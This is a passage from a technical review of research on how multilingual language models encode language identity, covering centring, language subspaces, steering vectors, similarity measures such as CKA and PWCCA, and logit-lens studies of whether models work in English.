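The language-identification result is harder to interpret. In the 2019 version, centring cut accuracy from 91.9% to 28.5%, a far larger drop. Centring should cause a large drop, because if every language has the same mean, a logistic classifier minimises its loss by setting all its weights to zero, and then it can only guess. Accuracy did fall to chance with static word vectors for 44 languages, from 99.5% to 2.3%. The 85.3% for mBERT therefore suggests that the subtracted centroids didn't match the means of the classifier's data, or that the training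 differed from the usual procedure. That figure is a poor measure of how much language information remains after centring.

Word matching worked well without any centring. mBERT matched or beat FastAlign, a standard statistical tool, on all five language pairs, although FastAlign had a million extra translated sentences to learn from. Libovický and colleagues argue that centring can't affect this task because it changes all distances by the same amount, but this isn't true of the cosine distances they used. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but subtracting (1, 0) from both makes them point in opposite directions. So it remains open whether centring would help.

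The method clearly failed at translation-quality estimation, which means predicting how many corrections a human would need to make to a machine translation. The distance between the centred vectors of a sentence and its translation was almost useless for predicting this. A small network trained on the task reached a correlation of 0.419, and still reached 0.362 when given only the source sentence, so much of the predictable variation comes from how hard the sentence is to translate. Centred vectors can pick out a translation among unrelated sentences, but are apparently too coarse to distinguish a good translation from a slightly wrong one.

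Libovický and colleagues also tried training mBERT so that a classifier could not identify a text's language. A new classifier still identified the language from the averaged vectors 95.1% of the time, and retrieval did not improve.

### Turning one language into another

If the centroid carries the language, swapping centroids should change what language a model produces. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, fed English sentences to mBERT and changed every token's vector at one layer:

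$$\hat h = h+\alpha\,(c_{\text{French}}-c_{\text{English}})$$

The remaining layers then predicted a token at each position. Excluding tokens that both languages use, 42% of the output tokens were French with α = 1 at layer 10, and 96% were French with α = 3. But the output was not a translation. At α = 1, one sentence became "girl qui can help me est all la way across town", and at α = 3 it was mostly commas. A high conversion rate shows that the vector controls the vocabulary, but the output can still lose the original meaning.

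In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could translate single English words using the fixed vector that mBERT stores for each token. They subtracted the average English vector from a word's vector, added the average vector of one of 11 other languages, and looked for the token nearest the result. The correct translation came first 10.5% of the time and was in the top ten 46.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% and 24.4% when they left the word's vector unchanged.

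Gonen and colleagues got much better results than with the vector swap when they had mBERT complete a sentence stating what the word is in the target language. Its first answer was right 44.9% of the time. They conclude that mBERT stores most of its translation knowledge in a non-linear form. But completing the sentence uses all 12 layers, while the vector swap uses only the stored token vectors. The knowledge the swap misses could be in the layers' weights, or be linearly readable from a later layer, so the comparison doesn't establish how mBERT encodes it.

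Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, did a similar experiment on XLM-R with 88 languages. Moving the vectors by the difference between the two languages' centroids made the model predict many more target-language tokens. The effect was largest when they also removed the directions in which the target language hardly varies. With both changes, the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%.

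### A language subspace

Centring has a practical drawback, because one has to know a text's language to choose the right centroid. Gonen and colleagues avoided this by looking for a subspace that contains the language information for all languages at once. They trained a linear classifier to predict the language from a token's vector, deleted the directions that the classifier used, and trained a new one on what remained. They repeated this 20 times. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

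$$v' = v-(w\cdot v)\,w$$

After this step, w·v′ is 0 for every token, so w no longer distinguishes languages. The deleted directions span the language subspace. Each vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace, v_lang, and a part perpendicular to it, v_lex, which should hold the word's meaning.

To test the split, they clustered last-layer vectors from 15 languages and scored how well the clusters matched the languages, with 100 for a perfect match. The score was 80.5 for the full vectors, 90.4 for v_lang and 11.4 for v_lex. They also removed the language part while mBERT was processing English text. The share of English words among its top ten predictions fell from 78% to 41%, but the predictions were almost as similar in meaning to the original word as before. For "mother", Russian, Polish and Greek words for "mother" replaced words such as "father" and "native".

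The deleted subspace may hold information about more than language. The centroids of 15 languages can differ along at most 14 directions, but 20 classifiers for 15 languages can delete up to 300 of mBERT's 768 dimensions. The stable similarity scores are evidence that the deletion did little damage to word meaning, but it may still have damaged other information, such as grammar.

Chang and colleagues studied how each language's vectors vary around their mean in XLM-R. For each language, they found the subspace that accounts for most of this variation, typically with 335 of the model's 768 dimensions. Projecting one language's vectors onto another language's subspace made the model's predictions much worse. But if they first shifted that subspace to pass through the mean of the vectors being projected, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with the language's own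 subspace. From layer 6 to layer 11, the average difference between two languages' subspaces was no larger than rotating one of them by five degrees would produce.

This shows that languages vary along similar directions, but not that translations lie at the same points. The swapped French animals would pass the same test. Chang and colleagues found better evidence of alignment when they fitted axes to separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. Along these axes, tokens clustered by part of speech, whatever their language. They fitted the axes on all the languages together, so this is an easier test than transferring a probe to a new language. They also fitted axes to separate the languages. Along those, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one.

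Chang and colleagues describe the language-sensitive and language-neutral axes as orthogonal, but caution that low-dimensional subspaces are likely to be orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. Of their 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European and only two are African, so the subspaces may look more alike than they would in a broader sample.

### Switching the language of a decoder

In decoders, researchers have found individual neurons that are active mainly for one language. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) located them mostly in the first and last few layers. Setting these neurons to fixed values changed how likely the model was to write in the corresponding language.

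Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for sparse features instead. They measured the share of tokens on which a feature is active in each of 15 languages, then scaled these shares to add up to 1, giving p₁ to p₁₅. They scored each feature by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{15}p_k\ln p_k$$

which is 0 for a feature active in one language only and about 2.71 for a feature equally active in all of them. They kept features with low entropy that were also active in nearly every text in their language. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified.

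Most of these features were in the middle and late layers, as were the language-specific neurons that Andrylie and colleagues found in the same model. The disagreement with the 2024 study about early layers may therefore come from the choice of model or selection rule. Suppressing a language's features mainly made the model worse at that language. Strengthening them made the model more likely to write in that language without a prompt, although strong settings also produced incoherent text.

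Some of the features track what people write about in a language. One Thai feature responds to the word for Thailand, and several Korean ones respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Centroids can also mix language with topic when they are computed from different texts for each language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by computing its language vectors from the same questions in English and the target language.

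*CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that the simplest method, steering with the difference between two languages' mean activations, still works best for changing a decoder's output language. It outperforms steering with directions from principal component analysis or from linear discriminant analysis, the method Chang and colleagues used to find their axes. Discriminant analysis may do worse because it looks for the direction that separates two languages most reliably, which need not be the direction that makes a vector from one language typical of the other.

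Two other methods intervene more selectively. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds the steering vector only at tokens where features of the original language are active, to reduce the harm to text in other languages. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) removes a language direction during generation to stop small Qwen and Llama models from switching to the wrong language.

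### How independent are the directions?

If language directions overlap, steering a model towards French might also push it towards Spanish. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much these directions overlap in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used the output vectors, which a decoder compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. For each of the 28 pairs among eight languages, they computed a direction by averaging the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations.

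Some dimensions vary a lot across the whole vocabulary and would dominate an ordinary dot product. Marinov and colleagues therefore compared two directions a and b with

$$\langle a,b\rangle=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. On this measure, most directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns.

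Like Rahbar's 272 language pairs, the 28 directions are not independent, because they come from only eight languages. If the eight languages' vectors were orthogonal to each other and equally long, any two directions with no language in common would also be orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-orthogonality can arise by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they put more weight on the exceptions.

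They also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, as do the four Romance ones, and they interpret this as a sign of hierarchical organisation. But any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron. The distances within a tetrahedron are more informative, since closely related languages lie nearer to each other. Adding the directions to a model's activations changed the odds of particular next words as expected, but gave little control over the language of longer text.

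### Language or script?

All eight of those languages use the Latin alphabet. When languages use different scripts, a "Hindi" neuron might respond to the Hindi language or only to Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by converting sentences into Latin letters. They then selected language-specific neurons and sparse features again, using entropy as Andrylie and colleagues did, and measured the overlap between the new and old sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

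For languages with non-Latin scripts, the overlap between original and romanised text was typically below 0.3. The romanised text also had almost no units in common with English, so the model did not treat it as English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between original and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The same patterns appeared in Llama and Gemma models with eight and nine billion parameters.

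Verma and colleagues conclude that models organise languages by surface form more than by structure. But romanising a Hindi sentence is the more severe change, since it replaces nearly all the tokens, whereas shuffling the words keeps nearly all of them. A unit that detects common Hindi tokens would show the same pattern, responding much less to romanised text than to shuffled text, even if other units tracked Hindi grammar closely. Romanised Chinese also loses information, because many characters share the same spelling in Latin letters. Serbian would be a cleaner test, since people routinely write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and a model may have seen plenty of both.

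The selection rule picks units that distinguish languages, so it leaves out any unit that represents a meaning or a grammatical category in all of them. The results therefore show that the language signal depends on script, but not that the models' other representations do. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, and mBERT transferred part-of-speech tagging from Urdu to Hindi despite the change of script.

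The intervention results are also less clear than Verma and colleagues' summary that the units unaffected by surface changes matter most for generation. The team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. The table shows the factor by which perplexity changed in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Neurons changed | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Active in both scripts, set to the other language's average | 0.95 | 1.05 |
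| Active in the native script only, set to the other language's average | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Active with and without shuffling, set to zero | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Active without shuffling only, set to zero | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The shuffling results fit the summary, but the script results count against it, because the neurons tied to one script had a much larger effect. In Llama-3-8B, changing the Hindi neurons tied to the native script multiplied perplexity by 7.74. The 0.31 isn't an improvement, because the model had switched from Hindi to English. The neurons tied to the native script seem to control which language the model writes, as one would expect from the steering experiments.

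### Do language vectors contain grammar?

A language's grammatical type includes facts such as whether adjectives come before nouns and whether verbs come before objects. Researchers test whether language vectors encode these facts by training a probe to predict them, using labels from a database such as URIEL or WALS. Each language has only one label per feature, so collecting more sentences from a language does not give the probe more examples.

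Early work used translation systems and other networks that learn a vector for each language. In 2017, Malaviya, Neubig and Littell trained a network to translate 1,017 languages into English and predicted URIEL features from its internal vectors. Their predictions were better than a baseline based on each language's relatives and geographic neighbours. In 2018, Bjerva and Augenstein learned language vectors alongside tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and word inflection, and predicted WALS features from them. In work published in 2022, Choenni and Shutova extended typology probes to pretrained encoders, including mBERT and XLM-R. According to a summary of this research by Chang and colleagues, such probes work especially well on the language-sensitive part of the representations.

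High accuracy alone doesn't show that a vector contains grammar, because related languages tend to have the same features. Take twelve languages from four groups and ask where the adjective usually goes:

| Group | Languages | Adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | English, German, Swedish | before the noun |
| Turkic | Turkish, Kazakh, Uzbek | before the noun |
| Romance | Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | after the noun |
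| Semitic | Arabic, Hebrew, Maltese | after the noun |

Suppose the vectors encode only each language's group. If a researcher holds out one language at a time, the probe classifies all twelve correctly. For Portuguese, it gives the answer it learned from Spanish and Italian, because the vector identifies Portuguese as a Romance language. If the researcher holds out all three Romance languages together, the probe has no training examples from that group. It can only give the most common answer among the other nine languages, "before the noun", which is wrong. The same happens with each of the other groups, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although the vectors haven't changed.

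This shortcut is plausible because centroids, steering vectors and Chang and colleagues' axes all group languages by family. Germanic and Romance are both branches of Indo-European, so a strict test would hold out both. Unrelated neighbouring languages can also borrow each other's grammar or script, which is a reason to hold out whole regions. However, Bjerva and Augenstein reported high accuracy on language families absent from the probe's training data, which is much stronger evidence than high accuracy on single held-out languages.

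Languages that differ from their relatives provide another good test. Amharic is Semitic, but it puts the verb after the object, unlike Arabic and Hebrew. A probe that only detects the family would get Amharic's word order wrong.

Verma and colleagues ran typology probes on Llama and Gemma, cross-validating over languages. This allows the shortcut unless each language family is kept entirely in either the training or the test data. They could decode a language's family from the early layers onwards, so the information needed for the shortcut was available throughout. They could decode features of the sound system only from the deepest layers, and they interpret this as growing abstraction. But as with Lauscher and colleagues' correlations, the sound system may only be a proxy for family relationship.

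Their scores are also likely to be too high, because each group's score is that of its best-predicted feature. With few languages and many features, some feature will usually be predictable by luck.

Neurons that responded to both native and romanised text predicted typological features best, so this information isn't tied to script alone. However, neurons selected only on shuffled text did about as well as neurons selected only on normal text. If the probes relied on word order in the sentences, the neurons selected on shuffled text should have done worse. The probes may instead rely on the vocabulary, or on the language family that the vocabulary indicates. Testing a word-order probe on language vectors computed from shuffled sentences would help to check this.

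A probe could pass these tests even if the model does not use the information. Verma and colleagues did not find a small set of neurons that selectively disrupts grammatical structure. A direct test would move a language's vectors along the direction for adjective order and check whether the model then puts adjectives on the other side of the noun while still writing in the same language.

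## At which layers do languages converge?

The obvious layer to choose for a probe that serves several languages is the one where their representations are most alike. Two groups looked for this layer in mBERT by comparing translated sentences at each of its 12 layers. One concluded that the languages grow apart with depth, and the other that they first converge.

### Two opposite profiles of mBERT

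Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, used PWCCA to compare 28 languages. Their data were 15,000 sentence pairs from XNLI, which labels each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first. For half of the languages, they used machine translations of the pairs. They represented each pair by the vector of the classification token, a marker at the start of every input whose final vector is meant to summarise the whole input.

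The scores were highest near the input and fell from layer to layer, except for a jump at the last one. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that mBERT divides its space among languages instead of using an interlingua. They also built family trees from the scores, and from layer 6 upwards these trees grouped Turkish, Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek together despite their different scripts. In lower layers, the trees followed shared tokens more closely and often left Kazakh, which uses Cyrillic, out of the group. But a family tree is weak evidence of separation, because French can be closer to Spanish than to Turkish even if all three are close together.

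In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) averaged the token vectors in each sentence and used CKA to compare 1,000 translated sentences. The score for English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. Other languages showed the same pattern before and after fine-tuning.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on a similarity score. They reset two neighbouring layers to random weights, fine-tuned the whole model on an English task, and compared the result with a model that had kept its pretrained weights. The table shows the change in score in points.

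| Task | Tested on | Intact model | Layers 1–2 reset | Layers 5–6 reset | Layers 11–12 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | English | 89.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Parsing | Other languages | 53.2 | −15.8 | −3.4 | +1.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | English | 96.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Other languages | 79.4 | −8.9 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Finding names | English | 83.3 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
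| Finding names | Other languages | 64.2 | −8.3 | −3.1 | −0.1 |

Muller and colleagues conclude that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers make predictions in a way that doesn't depend on the language. The last column is good evidence for the claim about the upper layers. Layers 11 and 12 started from random weights and were trained only on English examples, yet they worked about as well for other languages as the pretrained layers did. Layer 10 must therefore supply much of the information in a form that a readout trained on English can use for other languages.

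The results for layers 1 and 2 are harder to interpret. English fine-tuning can repair a random layer for English tokens but has little chance to repair it for Russian ones. Transfer would therefore drop even if these layers processed each language separately without aligning them. Muller and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar text causes such a drop. With the lowest layers reset, parsing scores fell by only 0.9 points on English literature, compared with 5.8 on French. But English literature still consists of English tokens, so this control doesn't rule out that fine-tuning failed to repair the layers for French tokens.

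They also report that average CKA correlates with the gap between training-language and target-language scores, at 0.76 for parsing and 0.47 for finding names. They presumably subtracted the scores in the opposite order from the one they describe, because otherwise the positive correlation would mean that languages with more similar representations transfer worse.

### Why the measures disagreed

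The two groups had used different sentences, similarity scores and ways of summarising a sentence. In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) tried all the combinations on the same 10,000 XNLI examples, pairing English with each of five other languages.

| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | Falls with depth | Rises | Rises |
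| Average of all tokens | Rises slightly | Rises | Rises |

The languages diverge only when the classification token is combined with PWCCA. Changing either choice removes the effect.

The classification token is a poor summary of the sentence in the lower layers. It starts with the same vector in every sentence and gains information about the other tokens only through attention. During pretraining, mBERT uses the token's last-layer vector to predict whether one sentence follows another, so nothing directly trains the earlier vectors to be summaries. Del and Fishel compared each sentence's classification vector with those of 10,000 candidate sentences in the other language. In the layers up to the fourth, the nearest candidate was almost never the translation. Accuracy improved in later layers, but averaging all the token vectors was still about 30 percentage points more accurate.

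Cosine similarity hides this problem. In the lower layers, the cosine between the classification vectors of two translations was close to 1, but so was the cosine between those of two random sentences. This happens when the vectors lie in a narrow cone. For example, two unrelated sentences at (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, because they share a large first coordinate that carries no information about either sentence. Without that coordinate, their cosine is 0.

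PWCCA subtracts the mean, so the cone does not affect it. However, it is built from correlations, which ignore the size of differences. If the classification vectors in layer 1 differ only very slightly, and those differences reflect something like sentence length, translations will still correlate well. This may explain the high PWCCA scores near the input. It would also fit the results for the other two measures, because SVCCA drops directions with little variance and CKA discounts them more heavily than PWCCA does.

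The measures also differ in which changes to the vectors affect their scores. Ordinary CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. SVCCA does so only if the subspace it keeps stays the same, and CKA's score can change. Singh and colleagues describe the CCA family, including PWCCA, as invariant to affine transformations, but Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive even to rotation. The correlations that PWCCA averages are invariant, but their weights depend on the axes used for one of the two languages' vectors.

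*Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) finds that SVCCA rises with depth on the same classification vectors, and cites this sensitivity to the axes as the reason PWCCA is unreliable here. That sensitivity could be useful within a single model, but PWCCA doesn't use it to match the languages. If the weights come from the English vectors, exchanging two axes in French leaves the score unchanged. Like CKA, PWCCA would therefore fail to detect the swapped animals in the first section.

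### When a few directions decide the score

CKA has the opposite weakness, because high-variance directions can dominate the score. Suppose English and French vectors have eleven uncorrelated coordinates. Ten have a variance of 1 and match perfectly between translations. The eleventh has a variance of 100 and is unrelated in the two languages. After a common factor cancels, CKA's numerator is 10 and its denominator is 10 + 100², so the score is 0.001. If only the eleventh coordinate matches, perhaps because it tracks sentence length, the score is 0.999.

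Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a related result about shifting some of the points a long way in one direction. In an image classifier, they shifted the vectors for a group of images without moving any across the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted vectors fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier still got more than 90% right on both. Moving the vector for a single image far enough also changed CKA drastically. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero even for networks that compute the same function, for instance when one duplicates features.

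In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) trained three encoders from scratch on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The encoders differed only in where they normalise their activations. In one, called Normformer, CKA between languages dropped to about zero from layer 6 to layer 12, and did so again when they retrained it from a different random start.

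Yet after fine-tuning on English XNLI, Normformer was right 79% of the time in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian, about the same as the other two. In the layers where CKA was near zero, PWCCA and SVCCA gave scores of 0.5 to 0.8, and the nearest of 10,000 French sentences was the correct translation more than half the time. Del and Fishel suspect that CKA's weighting or normalisation is responsible for the low scores, but they did not trace the cause. Deleting the few directions with the most variance and recomputing CKA would be a simple test.

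They propose average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) instead. Since both languages pass through the same model, neuron *i* in English can be compared directly with neuron *i* in French:

$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_i)\bigr|$$

Here d is the number of neurons, and x_i and y_i are the values of neuron i on the English sentences and their translations. ANC weights every neuron equally, so in the example with eleven coordinates it is about 0.91 when the ten small ones match and 0.09 when only the large one matches. On Normformer, ANC showed similarity in the deeper layers that CKA did not detect.

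The absolute value is a questionable choice. Del and Fishel justify it by noting that the next layer can reverse a neuron's sign with a negative weight. But a probe trained on English has one weight per neuron and can't reverse that weight's sign for French alone. In the first section's example, French exchanges the first two coordinates of *dog*, *cat* and *wolf*. Each of those coordinates then has a correlation of −0.98 between the languages, which would reveal the swap if ANC kept the sign. ANC instead counts it as 0.98, even though the English probe labels French dogs as cats.

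### Comparing scores with chance

Rahbar's test with a shuffled copy showed that even unrelated vectors get a positive CKA score. If X and Y hold n vectors each, and one of them is shuffled so that sentences no longer line up with their translations, the average score over all possible shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the λ_i are the variances along the principal directions. D, the effective dimension, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of directions if they all vary equally. With 1,000 sentences, chance is about 0.05 for an effective dimension of 50 and 0.40 for 400. With 10,000 sentences, these fall to 0.005 and 0.04. The peak of 0.78 that Muller and colleagues found on 1,000 sentences is therefore probably well above chance. But effective dimension can change from layer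 to layer, so part of a profile's shape could come from chance alone.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this inflates scores for wider models, and that reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates them for deeper ones. Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs many times and find a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed, typically the top 5%. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

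$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The separately trained Goldfish models have a CKA of 0.78 and a shuffled score of 0.17. Using the shuffled score as a rough threshold for chance lowers the CKA only to 0.73, so chance explains little of the similarity.

Calibration can also make a large difference when comparing language models with vision models. Gröger and colleagues did this on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the calibration handles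 the maximum over layers. When they compared models at the middle or last layer instead, calibrated CKA still changed with model size in the same direction as before calibration. A layer-by-layer comparison of languages can avoid this dispute by comparing each layer with its own shuffled pairs.

There are other ways to account for chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a corrected CKA that can fall below zero. *ContraSim* (2023) tests similarity measures by checking whether they score a batch of translations above ten randomly chosen batches.

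But shuffling also breaks trivial links between translations, which tend to have similar lengths and often share names, numbers and punctuation. An untrained copy of the model preserves these links, so comparing it with the trained model shows what training added. This comparison matters most for the lower layers. Davari and colleagues found that a trained image network's early layers had high CKA with those of an untrained network, even though their filters looked completely different.

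### Larger models and languages with less text

Del and Fishel applied ANC to versions of XLM-R with up to 10.7 billion parameters and to XGLM decoders with up to 7.5 billion. In all of them, cross-lingual similarity rose after the first layers and fell again towards the end. They had validated ANC partly by checking whether it reproduced this pattern in mBERT and the smallest XLM-R, so only the results on the other models are new evidence for the pattern.

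The fall in similarity at the last layers makes sense for models that have to predict words in the input language. Kudugunta and colleagues' translation encoder, which doesn't have to do this, showed no such fall when translating into English. The shared middle layers still contain information about which language the input is in. ANC and CKA both ignore constant shifts, so two languages can score as highly similar even when a simple classifier can tell them apart.

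The exact location of the shared layers varies. Muller and colleagues found the peak at layer 5 of mBERT, while Del and Fishel (2021) found it at layer 7 of the smallest XLM-R, which also has 12 layers. Newer decoders don't fit the profile neatly. The language-specific features that Andrylie and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B were mostly in the middle and late layers, not just at the two ends, and Bogdanov and Huang's swaps between languages disrupted Gemma-3-4B at every depth they tested.

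Languages with little training text may not follow the usual profile. Del and Fishel used CKA to compare all 378 pairs of 28 languages in both mBERT and XLM-R. Most languages, including Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, converged in the middle layers, but Hindi and Urdu, and possibly Swahili and Thai, stayed far from the rest. On t-SNE plots, English, French and German mixed in layers 5 to 8, while Swahili and Urdu remained separate.

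Hindi and Urdu formed a branch of their own, which fits the successful transfer of part-of-speech tagging from Urdu to Hindi in mBERT. Their distance from the other languages needs checking with a second measure, because a few outlying sentences could lower a language's CKA with all the others. Del and Fishel's later work on larger models doesn't provide this check, because it averaged ANC over English paired with French, German, Russian and Estonian, and left out languages with very little text.

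Retrieval scores are easier to extend to such languages because they need only translated sentences and are less sensitive to a few extreme vectors. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) used parallel sentences to measure how well the representations of other languages align with English in models trained mostly on English. Across languages, its scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with task performance. This suggests that models perform worse in languages whose representations align less well with English. However, more training text could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that better alignment would improve performance.

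## Do large language models work in English or in a language-neutral space?

Similarity scores can show that a model represents different languages similarly in its middle layers, but not whether those shared representations are language-neutral or closer to English. Many large language models learned mostly from English text, so they might turn a French question into something like English, work out the answer in that form and turn it back into French. Researchers have looked for this by decoding the middle layers' representations into words.

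### The logit lens

A decoder scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last layer's normalised vector with the token's output vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because every layer produces vectors of the same size, a researcher can do the same calculation on an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

$$p^{(j)}=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(j)})\bigr)$$

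Here h^(j) is the vector after layer j, and the rows of U are the output vectors. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. But the model is trained to fit only the last layer's vectors to U, so the results may mean little in earlier layers. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

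In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate a fifth, *fleur* (flower), as 花. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that the lens directly gave the probability of both the Chinese word and its English translation.

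In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English version had a noticeable probability. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese only in the last ten. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, and when the output language was German, French or Russian. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. When that word was Chinese, its probability rose at least as early as that of its English version, perhaps because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

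Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first. They measured how close the vectors lie to the directions that the output vectors mostly use. Until layer 70, this closeness was only about 20% of a typical output vector's, so much of what the vectors contain has no bearing on the next word yet, and the lens can't detect it.

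A language-neutral vector can decode as an English word. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "flower" and the second for the language, with negative values for English and positive ones for Chinese. The output vector of *flower* is (2, −1) and that of 花 is (1, 1). A middle-layer vector of (3, 0) is language-neutral, but it scores 6 for *flower* and 3 for 花. If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give *flower* a probability of 95%. A later layer then adds 4 to the language coordinate, the scores change to 2 and 7, and the model outputs 花. An English vector, such as (3, −1), would also decode as *flower*.

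### Do models decide in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. When Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared first as *water*, *lake* and *sun*, while *du* and *le* did not appear first in English.

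These counts can't distinguish an English vector from a neutral one that decodes as English. They also cover only English equivalents, so they don't show whether German words sometimes appear before the model produces French ones.

In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it to the model's activations while it wrote in another. Directions computed from English worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. They argue that the choice of language would make little difference in a universal space. But English may give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction because the models know English best.

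*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) offers some evidence that the context can still determine the output language when a direction is computed from English text. A direction for "antonym", computed from English prompts, made Llama-3.1-70B give the Spanish antonym of a Spanish word. An English answer was also possible, because the prompt contained examples of translation into English.

Schut and colleagues also mixed the activations for the same question in two languages, such as English and Dutch questions about the capital of Canada. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, which is expected if the language and the answer are separate parts of the vector. However, the models tended to answer in English.

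### Three explanations

At least three explanations could account for the English words decoded from the middle layers. The model may use English as a pivot, so that every input takes on an English form. It may use a neutral space whose vectors happen to decode as English. Or only some languages may share a space, while others remain separate. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | English pivot | Neutral space that decodes as English | Partial overlap |
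|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens in the middle layers | English words | English words | English words for some languages |
| Averaging a concept's activations over several non-English languages | Works | Works | Works for well-aligned languages |
| Patching activations from English prompts into other languages | Works best | Works no better than other languages | Depends on the language |
| Probe that doesn't use the output vectors | Finds English | Finds no dominant language | Finds the input language for some languages |
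| Training without English | Another pivot, or no shared layers | Shared layers remain | Shared layers remain for some languages |

The first two tests can't distinguish an English pivot from a neutral space, but the second can rule out a fourth possibility, that each language has a separate version of every concept.

### Patching in the average of a concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one for translating the German word for "book" into Italian and one for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it answered "book" in Italian. The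 output language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept does.

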